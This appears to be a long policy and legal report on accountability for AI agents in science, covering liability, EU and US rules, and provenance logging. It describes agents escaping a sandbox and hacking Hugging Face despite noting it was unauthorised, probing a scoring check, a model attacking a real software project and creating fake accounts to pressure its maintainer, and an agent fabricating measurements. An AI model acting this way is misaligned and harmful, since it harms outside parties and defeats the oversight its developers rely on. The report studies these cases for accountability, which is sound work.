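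A contract claim would avoid the rule on financial loss. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and had presumably accepted terms of use that forbid hacking. But the agents used other customers' credentials, so the two sides could dispute whether OpenAI's contract covered the agents' actions.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets a company sue if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year, which an investigation on this scale would easily exceed. However, the act bars civil claims for negligent design of software, and the person who accessed the computer must have done so intentionally. Hugging Face would therefore face the same problem as a prosecutor.

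### Why hacking crimes fit badly

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and others wrote that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. Had a human attacker written these notes, the case would have been easy, because prosecutors normally struggle to find such clear evidence that a hacker knew the access was unauthorised.

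The agent is not a legal person, so that evidence cannot be used against it in court. Liability requires a human being or a company with the necessary state of mind, which under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally means intentional or knowing access without authorisation. Even the offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who accessed the computer intentionally. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack practice targets. By OpenAI's account, they learned of the agents' role at Hugging Face a week after the attack ended.

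Prosecutors can charge those who act through others, but only if someone had a guilty mind. Someone who tricks an innocent person into carrying out a crime is guilty of it if they meant the crime to happen. A US company can be guilty of a crime, but only if an employee committed it. Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge if a person strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's own network. That may have been careless, but it falls well short of knowing about an attack on another company and ignoring it.

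Matthias's responsibility gap is therefore wider in criminal law than in the civil cases. Legislatures could narrow it by punishing the failure to control agents rather than the hacking. Similarly, under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A comparable offence for AI agents would depend on the company's precautions, which a court can examine, and prosecutors would not have to prove what the company intended. The law would also have to define adequate containment clearly, or researchers might avoid the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour.

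### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

Responsibility is more divided than in OpenAI's case, because Anthropic trained the model while AISI designed and ran the test. AISI's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), acknowledges in its title both the institute's incident and the model's alignment failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) notes that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic did not excuse the model on those grounds and called its conduct "a severe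 form of dishonesty".

AISI replayed the scenario to find out whether the model had misunderstood its situation. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, though when asked separately, the model often said attacking would be harmful. A clearer prompt would therefore not have been enough, and the experimenter needed a technical barrier between the agent and the outside world. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

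The legal routes open to California would be little help here. Consumer protection law is a poor fit because AISI does not sell the model or compete for customers. The maintainer could in principle sue the government for negligence, but there was no harm to compensate. Britain's main hacking offence, in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, has the same gap as the American law because it requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. English law also generally shields government departments from prosecution.

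AISI and Anthropic both published explanations within about three months. This met the duty to explain, which is one part of accountability, and let outsiders compare accounts from each side of the test. But each organisation chose what to publish, and neither had to satisfy an independent investigator. If a university's agents did the same thing to someone else's software project, its owner would depend just as heavily on the university's willingness to investigate itself.

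## What regulators and funders require of AI used for research

California could sue OpenAI only after the break-in, but regulators and funders can impose duties in advance, such as publishing a safety plan, naming someone to manage risk or reporting a dangerous test. Most new AI duties apply to the companies that develop AI models, while research laboratories answer mainly to their funders.

### The research exclusions in the EU AI Act

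The EU's AI Act sets duties according to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applicants and scoring exams among the high-risk uses of AI. The Act has two exclusions for research.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, excludes any AI system or model that its developer created specifically for scientific research and that has no other purpose once in use. The exclusion also covers its output.

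Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, either to a customer or within the developer's own organisation. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded.

Suppose the vendor in the polymer example built its agents for chemistry research and sells them only for that purpose. Article 2(6) probably excludes the agents and the protocols they write, since it is not limited to universities or unpaid work. But if the vendor also markets the agents to factories for quality control, research is no longer their sole purpose.

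The language model those agents run on is harder to exclude because its developer built it for general use. AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, cites respect for the freedom of science as a reason for the exclusions, but says that "any other AI system" used for research should remain under the Act. A chemist who plans a reaction with a general chatbot is therefore using a regulated system, though a specialised agent for the same task may be excluded.

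The Act would require little of either chemist, because research is not itself a high-risk use and the duties for general-purpose models fall on the models' developers. The university would mainly have to help its staff learn about AI.

Connecting an agent to laboratory equipment could bring stricter duties if the agent counted as a safety component of a machine. The June 2026 amendments, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), narrow the definition of that term. AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, not merely because it works inside a regulated machine. Under this definition, software that shuts down an overheating reactor could be high-risk, but the agent that chose the dangerous reaction in branch B probably would not be.

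The Act defines real-world testing as testing "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". If the vendor tests its agents by having the cloud laboratory make real chemicals, that probably still counts as laboratory testing, however dangerous the chemicals are. A trial on the manufacturer's production line would count as real-world testing, but the Act's detailed conditions, such as giving the authorities a test plan, would apply only if the system is high-risk.

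If a university group builds a tool for its own research and later sells it, the Article 2(8) exclusion no longer applies. The group could still rely on Article 2(6) if it sold the tool only for science. Otherwise, its duties would depend on what buyers used the tool for.

Neither exclusion affects the EU rules on defective products, so a vendor outside the AI Act could still have to compensate an injured technician. However, the technician could not use a breach of the AI Act to have the product presumed defective, because the Act's rules do not apply to an excluded product.

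### Postponed duties and the code of practice

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed some of the EU AI Act's main duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Mondaq reports that rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into products moved to 2 August 2028. The EU delayed both sets of rules partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late.

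The delay makes little difference to the polymer project. A university that uses AI to rank job applicants gets 16 more months to comply.

The duties of general-purpose model developers matter more here. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers to the public. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, or show it in another way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains Commitment 8, which requires companies that sign to assign four responsibilities:

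- *Risk oversight:* supervising how the company manages systemic risk, for example through a board committee.
- *Risk ownership:* managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents.
- *Support and monitoring:* helping the risk owners and checking their work as it happens.
- *Risk assurance:* giving the board an independent assessment of whether the system works.

The company must describe this division in its safety framework. It must also provide the people responsible with enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The Commission's AI Office enforces the underlying legal duties and has been able to seek fines since August 2026.

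A clear division of responsibility could have helped OpenAI with the 27 June alert. The on-call staff would have known which senior person to call, and investigators would know whom to question.

Commitment 8 applies inside one company, though. The polymer project also involves a vendor, a university and a cloud laboratory, and the code does not require them to agree on who manages the risk of an unsafe protocol.

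### US rules for AI developers

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited to those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | California's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
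| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | New York's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies that agreed to it | Form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors | Voluntary |

None of these rules applies to the polymer group merely because it uses an agent. SB 53 would not cover the vendor either, unless it had trained such a large model itself or modified one heavily enough to count as its developer.

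SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send a summary of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

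Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised information about the incidents each year.

### Whether SB 53 covered the July break-in

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

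| Incident | How it applies to the July test |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this causes death or injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm, where the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The known damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
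| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's position was that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached the same conclusion, partly by interpreting SB 53 to exclude the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

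The exclusion appears only in the fourth definition and covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. It probably does not apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to make agents attack practice targets, not to make them deceive OpenAI.

The stronger argument against a duty to report is that the agents may not have used deception, since breaking out of an isolated network is not necessarily deceptive. But their search for a way past the scoring check they expected looks more like an attempt to fool a monitor. California would also have to show that this behaviour revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a law and AI research organisation, considers it "far from clear" whether the incident reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois would require disclosure.

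OpenAI told the public within two days of finding the connection to Hugging Face, so a 15-day deadline would not have sped up disclosure much. Reporting the warnings from May, June and early July would have been more useful, because a regulator who knew about them could have asked why the tests were continuing.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposed rule would cover the Hugging Face attack but not the takeover of OpenAI's own service. It might also miss the UK test, which involved no reported theft of confidential data.

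### Checking what companies report

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety measures and legally requires them to follow those measures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, supports this approach because AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to know which detailed rules will work. According to the report, the law generates evidence that can inform later rules, but California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

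The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that SB 53 had no systematic way to verify compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The July break-in supports the objection, since OpenAI and Hugging Face made it public themselves.

California has begun to fill this gap. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes a September 2026 law that sets standards for the independence of AI auditors and under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. In November, the state announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

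The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in the OpenAI case relies on laws other than SB 53, but it also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies include the framework OpenAI published under SB 53, the same facts could support a separate penalty under that law, even if the company had no duty to report the break-in.

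The White House Accord also relies on outside checks. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

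The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before those standards are due. Auditors also have a reason to avoid upsetting the companies that hire them, so California's independence rules are a useful addition. The Accord itself has no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, but a state could argue that the promise misled the public, much as Bonta argues about OpenAI's earlier assurances.

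### The Genesis Mission

Executive Order 14363 created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Department of Energy leads it (U.S. Department of Energy, *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions*, 2026). The order directs the department to build a shared platform of computers, datasets, AI models and agents, with tools for automated experiments.

The order gave the department 240 days, until 22 July 2026, to review the ability of robotic laboratories at its own sites and other participating federal facilities to run AI-directed experiments, and the technical and operating standards they would need. It also called for rules on security, data access and the ownership of inventions from AI-directed experiments. Outside partners would have to accept these rules to work with the Mission.

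These instructions apply to the federal government, and the president enforces them through the executive branch. They do not require a private cloud laboratory to have a person approve each reaction, and an injured technician could not sue for a breach of the order. The Mission could still influence private laboratories through its contracts. If the department required a standard log or safety check from every partner, a laboratory that wanted access to federal computers and data would have to adopt it.

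### What funders and institutions ask for

Grant conditions apply directly to the university and the lead scientist. Under its main rule on AI, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does not accept an application as the applicant's original work if AI substantially developed it. NIH also limits each lead scientist to six applications a year, because AI makes it easy to submit far more. If NIH discovers a violation after the award, it can withhold money, end the grant or refer the case for a misconduct investigation. A separate NIH rule bars peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write their critiques.

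These rules cover the writing and reviewing of proposals. If the polymer group had NIH funding, it could be penalized for letting its agents write the application, but the rules would not stop those agents from choosing a compound and ordering its synthesis. After the award, the group would still have to follow the misconduct rules in Part 93 and ordinary laboratory safety law. Federal science agencies must also follow the Gold Standard Science order on reproducibility.

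The European Commission's *Living Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research*, first published in 2024, ask scientists to take responsibility for AI output, disclose which AI tools they used substantially, and protect unpublished or personal data. They also call on research institutions to provide training and monitor how staff use AI, and on funders to ask applicants to be open about their use of it. The guidelines are not binding unless a university or funder writes them into its own rules.

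*Building the Future of Science*, an October 2026 playbook from the Aspen Institute, a US nonprofit, is also advisory. It draws on discussions and reviews with 47 participants from seven countries, who considered how researchers can preserve provenance, reproducibility and accountability as AI systems change. The playbook leaves institutions and scientific communities to decide what evidence makes AI-enabled research credible. Its editors disclosed that they used Google Gemini to turn their detailed outlines into prose, then reviewed and substantially revised the text.

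Funders could require more than they do now. A grant agreement could require the polymer group to keep its agents' logs, name the person who approves physical experiments and report accidents. The university could then put the same terms into its contracts with the vendor and the cloud laboratory, which the grant rules do not cover directly. The burden would be greatest for small groups, so it would make sense to limit these terms to projects in which agents can order experiments or act on outside systems.

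### Should research be exempt?

Recital 25 bases the EU exclusions on scientific freedom. There is also a practical argument for them: a university group may not know what its system can do until it has run some experiments, and a requirement to prove the system safe first could prevent it from finding out. Strict testing rules could also discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities. Physical experiments remain subject to other rules, such as those on workplace safety and the screening of DNA orders.

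These arguments are strongest when a mistake stays inside the laboratory, but the Hugging Face attack began in a test that OpenAI had meant to contain. An exemption that lasts until release would apply while a developer knows least about a model and may have removed its safeguards, as OpenAI had.

The largest uncertainty in Europe is whether the EU AI Act covers agents that a company keeps for its own use. Pistillo (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this "an open question" in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and some companies may never release the agents that help them develop better AI.

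Pistillo argues that a company puts a system into service when it makes the system available to its own staff in the EU. On this reading, the Act covers internal agents unless the company developed and uses them solely for scientific research, but it does not cover tests that come before internal use. Agents that do only AI research may not qualify for the research exemption if the aim is a better commercial model, because Recital 25 deals separately with product-oriented research.

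Even on Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) would probably exempt a test like OpenAI's, on a model not yet in use. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage risks before release, but that duty is clearest for models they later sell in the EU. A company that runs its agents outside the EU could also argue that it never put them into service in the EU.

China exempts internal use more explicitly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies enforce, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to companies or research institutions that develop or use it without offering it to the public there. The exemption covers ordinary research, but it would also cover a powerful internal agent that could reach outside systems.

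A better test would be whether an agent can affect people outside the project. An agent that only reads papers needs little regulation, whether it belongs to a university or an AI company. An agent with access to the internet or hazardous equipment could do harm before anyone sells it, so its developer should have to contain it, monitor it and report serious escapes. The duty has to include monitoring because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its agents may never have to report one.

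## Records of what each agent did

A developer can monitor agents only if they leave records, and finding the cause of a false result later depends on the same records. In the polymer project, a university investigating the lead scientist would need to know where the published values came from, as would a journal or a court. Computer scientists agreed on a general format for recording this, known as a provenance model, years before language-model agents existed.

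### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published its provenance model, PROV, in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of a result with three kinds of thing:

- *Entities* are things with some fixed aspects, such as a data file, a chemical sample or a draft paper. A corrected version of a file is a new entity.
- *Activities* happen over time and use or produce entities. An analysis is an activity, and so is a synthesis.
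- *Agents* bear some responsibility for what happened. A PROV agent can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

The relations that join them have past-tense names (*used*, *wasGeneratedBy*) because they describe what happened, which may differ from the plan. PROV can also record the plan. In branch B, for example, the record could link the cloud laboratory's run to the protocol it was meant to follow, so an investigator could check whether the laboratory had departed from it.

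### A record for the polymer paper

The record below covers the version of branch A in which the laboratory's file of measurements at −30 °C arrives damaged and the analysis agent fills the gap with plausible values. It uses PROV-N, a notation that W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains with examples. The prefixes *lab* and *grp* show whether the laboratory or the polymer group created each name, and a dash stands for an optional detail, such as a time, that the record omits.

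| Line | Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `entity(lab:readings)` | There is a file of measurements from the laboratory |
| 2 | `entity(grp:table)` | There is a table of results |
| 3 | `entity(grp:paper)` | There is a paper |
| 4 | `activity(grp:analyse)` | An analysis took place |
| 5 | `activity(grp:write)` | Writing took place |
| 6 | `used(grp:analyse, lab:readings, -)` | The analysis used the measurements |
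| 7 | `wasGeneratedBy(grp:table, grp:analyse, -)` | The analysis produced the table |
| 8 | `used(grp:write, grp:table, -)` | The writing step used the table |
| 9 | `wasGeneratedBy(grp:paper, grp:write, -)` | The writing step produced the paper |
| 10 | `wasDerivedFrom(grp:paper, grp:table)` | Some of the paper's content came from the table |
| 11 | `agent(grp:analyst)` | There is an analysis agent |
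| 12 | `agent(grp:lead)` | There is a lead scientist |
| 13 | `wasAssociatedWith(grp:analyse, grp:analyst, -)` | The analysis agent had a role in the analysis |
| 14 | `actedOnBehalfOf(grp:analyst, grp:lead)` | The analysis agent worked for the lead scientist |

Suppose the manufacturer finds that the polymer turns brittle at −30 °C and complains. An investigator can work backwards from the paper:

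1. Lines 8 and 9 lead from the paper to the table. The numbers in the two match, so the writing step did not introduce the error.
2. Lines 6 and 7 lead from the table to the laboratory's file. Part of the file is unreadable, yet the table has a value in every cell.
3. The extra values must therefore have appeared during the analysis. Lines 13 and 14 name the agent that did it and the person it worked for.

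The record narrowed the search to two files, but the investigator still had to open and compare them. If the group had kept the record and deleted the files, the trace would have ended at step 1.

The record has no line stating that the table derives from the measurements. This omission matters because, as W3C warns, an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, the analysis agent opened the damaged file but did not get the invented values from it. Logging software that added a derivation line every time a step opened a file would wrongly record the damaged file as their source.

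The investigator can also follow the record forwards to find everything else that used the bad table, such as a second paper or a simulation. Tracing works across organisations if each uses the same name for a shared file. In the W3C primer, a blogger traces an error in a newspaper's crime chart back to a government dataset with a missing zip code, using records from the newspaper and a chart company.

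Line 14 cannot settle who is legally liable, although W3C defines acting on someone's behalf to mean that the other party "retains some responsibility for the outcome". The line is also only a claim by whoever wrote the record, and a delegation signed by the scientist would be better evidence. The record does not mention the vendor, although a PROV record can include the history of the agent itself, including who built it and which version ran.

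### What AI agents add

An ordinary analysis script treats a damaged file the same way each time, so its name and version explain most of what it did. Explaining what an AI agent did takes more information, because the agent chooses its own steps and may treat the same file differently on the next run.

| Additional detail | What it could reveal about the invented values |
|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | Whether anyone told the agent to fill gaps |
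| Model name, version and date of access | Whether the provider has changed the model since |
| Sampling settings, which control how random the output is | Whether another run might have gone differently |
| Retrieved sources | Whether the agent copied typical values from another paper |
| Tool calls, with inputs and outputs | Whether the program that read the file reported an error |
| Human approvals | What the lead scientist approved, and when |

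Agent software often records some of what each agent did, but in a log that isn't connected to the laboratory's data. *PROV-AGENT*, by Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), joins the two by adding types to PROV. It represents an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool use or model call as an activity. The record links each model call to its prompt, response and model settings. If a tool relied on the model's answer, a *wasInformedBy* relation connects the tool use to the model call.

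The software captures this as the agent works. Many agents reach their tools through MCP, and each MCP tool has defined inputs and outputs. A developer adds one line of code above the tool's definition, and the software then records the inputs and outputs of every call. A wrapper around the language model records its prompts and responses. For the agent itself, the first version stored only an identifier and a name, although the format has room for tool versions and other settings.

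Souza and colleagues tried it on a workflow for printing metal parts that imitates one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of the part, a physics model predicts the results of several control settings and a program scores them. A GPT-4o agent then picks a setting, and its choice influences the next decision, so one bad choice could affect thousands of layers.

The team demonstrated five kinds of query, including tracing a decision back to the first sensor reading, retrieving the prompt behind a surprising choice, and following a faulty decision into later layers. These queries show that the records contain the links needed for tracing. The team did not report how much the recording slowed the workflow or how often a trace reached the true cause of an error. The live connection from the printer's sensors to the simulation was also unfinished, so the test did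 not cover the messier data of a real print.

### Who writes the log

A log that an agent writes about itself is weak evidence, because an agent that invents measurements could also invent an account of where they came from. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant in which the surrounding application writes the log by watching the agent's actions. The agent also keeps a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions but has no tool for writing to the application's log.

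For each action, the application records the tool, its inputs, the time, the model and the files involved. It also labels the evidence linking each step to a file, so that an investigator can see which links to doubt. *Observed* means that the tool named the file or that comparing the folder before and after showed the change. *Inferred* means that a neighbouring step could have made the change instead. *Declared* means that the only evidence is the model's own report.

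The agent is not fully separated from the log. It has no dedicated tool for editing the log, but it can run commands with the researcher's own permissions, and a command might still be able to edit the log because it is a text file in the project folder. Brueckner and colleagues themselves list other gaps. The log omits software library versions and random seeds, and it does not yet cover work sent to remote computers. If one helper agent hands work to another, the application loses track of the second, which could leave the critical step in the polymer project unrecorded.

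### Packaging a run with its data and code

Even a good record is of little use to a journal if it stays inside the software that made it. Brueckner and colleagues gave 20 research tasks to K-Dense BYOK, Anthropic's Claude Science and Biomni Lab, a hosted research platform, and examined the folders of results. All 20 folders from K-Dense BYOK included a record of the software environment, but none from the other two did. K-Dense BYOK and Claude Science used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

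K-Dense employees designed, ran and scored the test, which is an obvious weakness. The environment records were also files that the agent wrote, not part of the application's own log. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Science keeps a history of each output, including the installed software, inside the application, so the result may show only that the exported files did not include this history. A reviewer who receives only those files would still lack it.

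Research Object Crate (RO-Crate) is a format for keeping such things together in a folder of ordinary files, with a machine-readable description of what each file is and how the files relate. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) explains that a crate can hold both a runnable workflow and the results of one particular run. The basic description covers only the whole workflow's inputs and outputs, but a detailed PROV trace can be included as a separate file. For the polymer paper, the basic description would link the laboratory's file to the paper without showing the analysis step, so an investigator would need the trace.

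*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) presents a later extension that can also describe individual computations with no workflow fixed in advance. The extension therefore suits agents, which decide their steps as they go.

Filling in the descriptions is tedious, and researchers have started to automate it. *PhenoIntel* (2026), a system for analysing images of plants, saves 12 files after every session, with instructions for repeating the work and a list of checksums, short codes that show whether a file has changed. In *LLMCrater* (2026), a language model writes the crate's description from the project's files. Its crates passed validation in both test cases. Validation checks only whether a description follows the RO-Crate rules, so a valid crate could still describe the invented measurements as laboratory data.

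### Hashes, signatures and what they prove

After a complaint, the polymer group would have a motive to edit its log. Hashing makes such edits detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short code, and changing a single character of the file changes the code.

In a hash chain, the code for each log entry also covers the code of the entry before it:

*hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)*

Suppose someone alters entry 40 in a log of 100. The stored code *h₄₀* no longer matches the entry. If they recalculate it, *h₄₁* no longer matches, and so on to the end. But anyone who controls the whole log can quickly recalculate all 61 codes, so the chain exposes the change only if someone else already holds a copy of *h₁₀₀*. The group could send that code to the journal with its manuscript. The journal would learn nothing about the log's contents but could later check that the log the group hands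 over is the same one.

A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the log, because it shows that someone with a particular secret key signed these exact contents. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want autonomous laboratories to have signed records that nobody can alter, and models and agents whose identity others can verify cryptographically. One institution could then rely on another's work without controlling its computers.

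Hashing, signing and chaining log entries does not make them true. The invented values at −30 °C have as valid a hash as real ones, and the vendor can sign a false log. A chain also does not reveal actions that nobody logged. K-Dense BYOK sometimes fingerprints a helper agent's files only when it collects them, so a match proves only that the file has not changed since then. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that signed records can establish where an agent came from and how its developer built it, but not why it acts as it does.

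### What a log leaves out

An agent's reasons for a decision are the hardest thing to establish from any log. Souza and colleagues offer a query for the reasoning behind a decision, which retrieves the text the model returned. That text may not describe the computation that produced the decision, so it is best treated as a possible explanation that needs checking.

Logs of sources have a similar weakness. A literature agent may retrieve ten papers and cite three, but the other seven were in the model's input and may have shaped its answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) argues that an audit trail should separate the documents an agent nominally used from those its output depended on. Otherwise, someone who cannot tamper with the data could still steer a conclusion by influencing what the agent retrieves.

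An investigator can answer some of these questions by experiment when reading the records is not enough. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) recommend changing one input at a time and repeating the check. If the result stays the same when it ought to change, the system did not use that input. In the polymer case, an investigator could give the analysis agent a file with absurd readings at −30 °C. If the table still contained sensible values, those values would not have come from the file. Because agents' output varies, the investigator would need several runs to be confident.

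Complete records can also expose information that should stay private, such as patients' details, unpublished ideas or the vendor's instructions to its agents. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) made a crate for a literature review in which hashes replace the confidential transcripts while the model's settings remain visible. If the group later hands over a transcript, an investigator can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. This works well for a court or a university, which can demand the transcript, but ordinary readers can't, so the hash is almost useless to them.

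### Whether anyone reads it

Eigner and colleagues say that most people who run agents never open the record of a model's reasoning. They offer no figures, but the volume of records alone makes the claim plausible. Anthropic's enzyme search used 949 agent sessions in less than a day. A reviewer who read 50 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing any particular one. Random sampling can therefore reveal a problem that affects many sessions, but it will usually miss a dataset invented in just one.

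Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes three levels of review: automated checks on everything, human review of random samples and flagged items, and full review of the most important claims. Automated checks would have been enough for the polymer paper. A program that compared the number of readable measurements in the laboratory's file with the number of values in the table would have found the mismatch.

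Someone must also act on what the checks find. OpenAI's monitoring flagged its agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and the staff who looked into the alert let the test continue.

### What an adequate record contains

Commercial software can already log prompts and tool calls. For Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, the open question is what a record needs to contain to support science rather than just keep a service running. They propose making the run the unit of record. A paper's final table may come from the last of 40 attempts, and a record of that table alone would omit the other 39. A record of the run includes the plan, the tool calls, the versions of data and models, the human approvals and the results of any checks. It should also describe any data an instrument discards while measuring, and give the reason.

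They also propose "disclosure-by-construction", in which software logs AI contributions automatically so that nobody has to declare them. This could help raise the low disclosure rates at medical journals, but it would miss text that a scientist pastes in from a chatbot outside the system. In July 2026 they rated the AISLE milestone that includes AI provenance as partially achieved, with completion due in the roadmap's second year.

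Other proposals address different parts of the problem. *ARISMA* (2026) is a set of guidelines for literature reviews that use AI. *Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets agents from different organisations share projects and laboratory equipment.

| Proposal | What the record should contain | Particular strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira da Silva and colleagues | The whole run, including computing hardware and estimates of uncertainty | Shows the path to a result as well as the result |
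| Mo | Full prompts and outputs, with links from data to conclusions | Names the person who must verify each AI contribution |
| Binkyte and colleagues | Model version, settings, prompts, outputs and human edits | Protects confidential text |
| *ARISMA* | What the model recommended and where people overruled it | Shows how reviewers avoided wrongly excluding studies |
| Eigner and colleagues | Each claim, the check it received and who made each decision | Tests whether the check addressed the claim in the paper |
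| Guo and colleagues | Who did each task, with the state of any instrument and any failures | Covers physical equipment |

The lists overlap a good deal, and nobody has shown by experiment which items investigators need. The strongest evidence that records help is still the test by Luo and colleagues, in which a language model judged projects more accurately when it had the logs and code.

One way to judge the lists is against the misconduct rules. Under Part 93, the lead scientist's position depends on what the scientist knew and did about the invented values. The prompts would show whether the scientist asked for them, and earlier runs would show whether the same agent had invented data before. A recorded approval shows only that someone clicked a button, so it would not establish whether the scientist read the warning in the log or compared any values with the laboratory's file.

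Software could log every file the scientist opened, but many researchers would reasonably object to such surveillance, and the log wouldn't show whether the scientist had read the files. It would be less intrusive to build the check into the approval. Before the group could submit the paper, the software would pick ten values at random from the table, ask the scientist to find each one in the laboratory's file, and save the answers with the run. If a tenth of the table's values were invented, a scientist who did this honestly would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them.

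## Reproducibility standards and how reproducibility is measured

Comparing a paper's values with the laboratory's file shows whether the group reported its measurements correctly, but not whether repeating the work would give the same result. Repeating a result can mean three different things.

| Test | What stays the same | What it reveals in the polymer project |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the pipeline | The question, the agents and their settings | Whether the agents would choose the same compound again |
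| Reproducing the result | The data and the code | Whether the paper's numbers follow from its data |
| Replicating the finding | Only the claim | Whether the additive keeps a new batch of polymer flexible |

The paper with invented measurements at −30 °C and one with a mislabelled sample would both pass a reproduction test. Rerunning the pipeline might expose the invented measurements, if the analysis agent reported the damaged file the second time instead of filling the gap. A new experiment would almost certainly expose them, because the polymer would turn brittle at that temperature.

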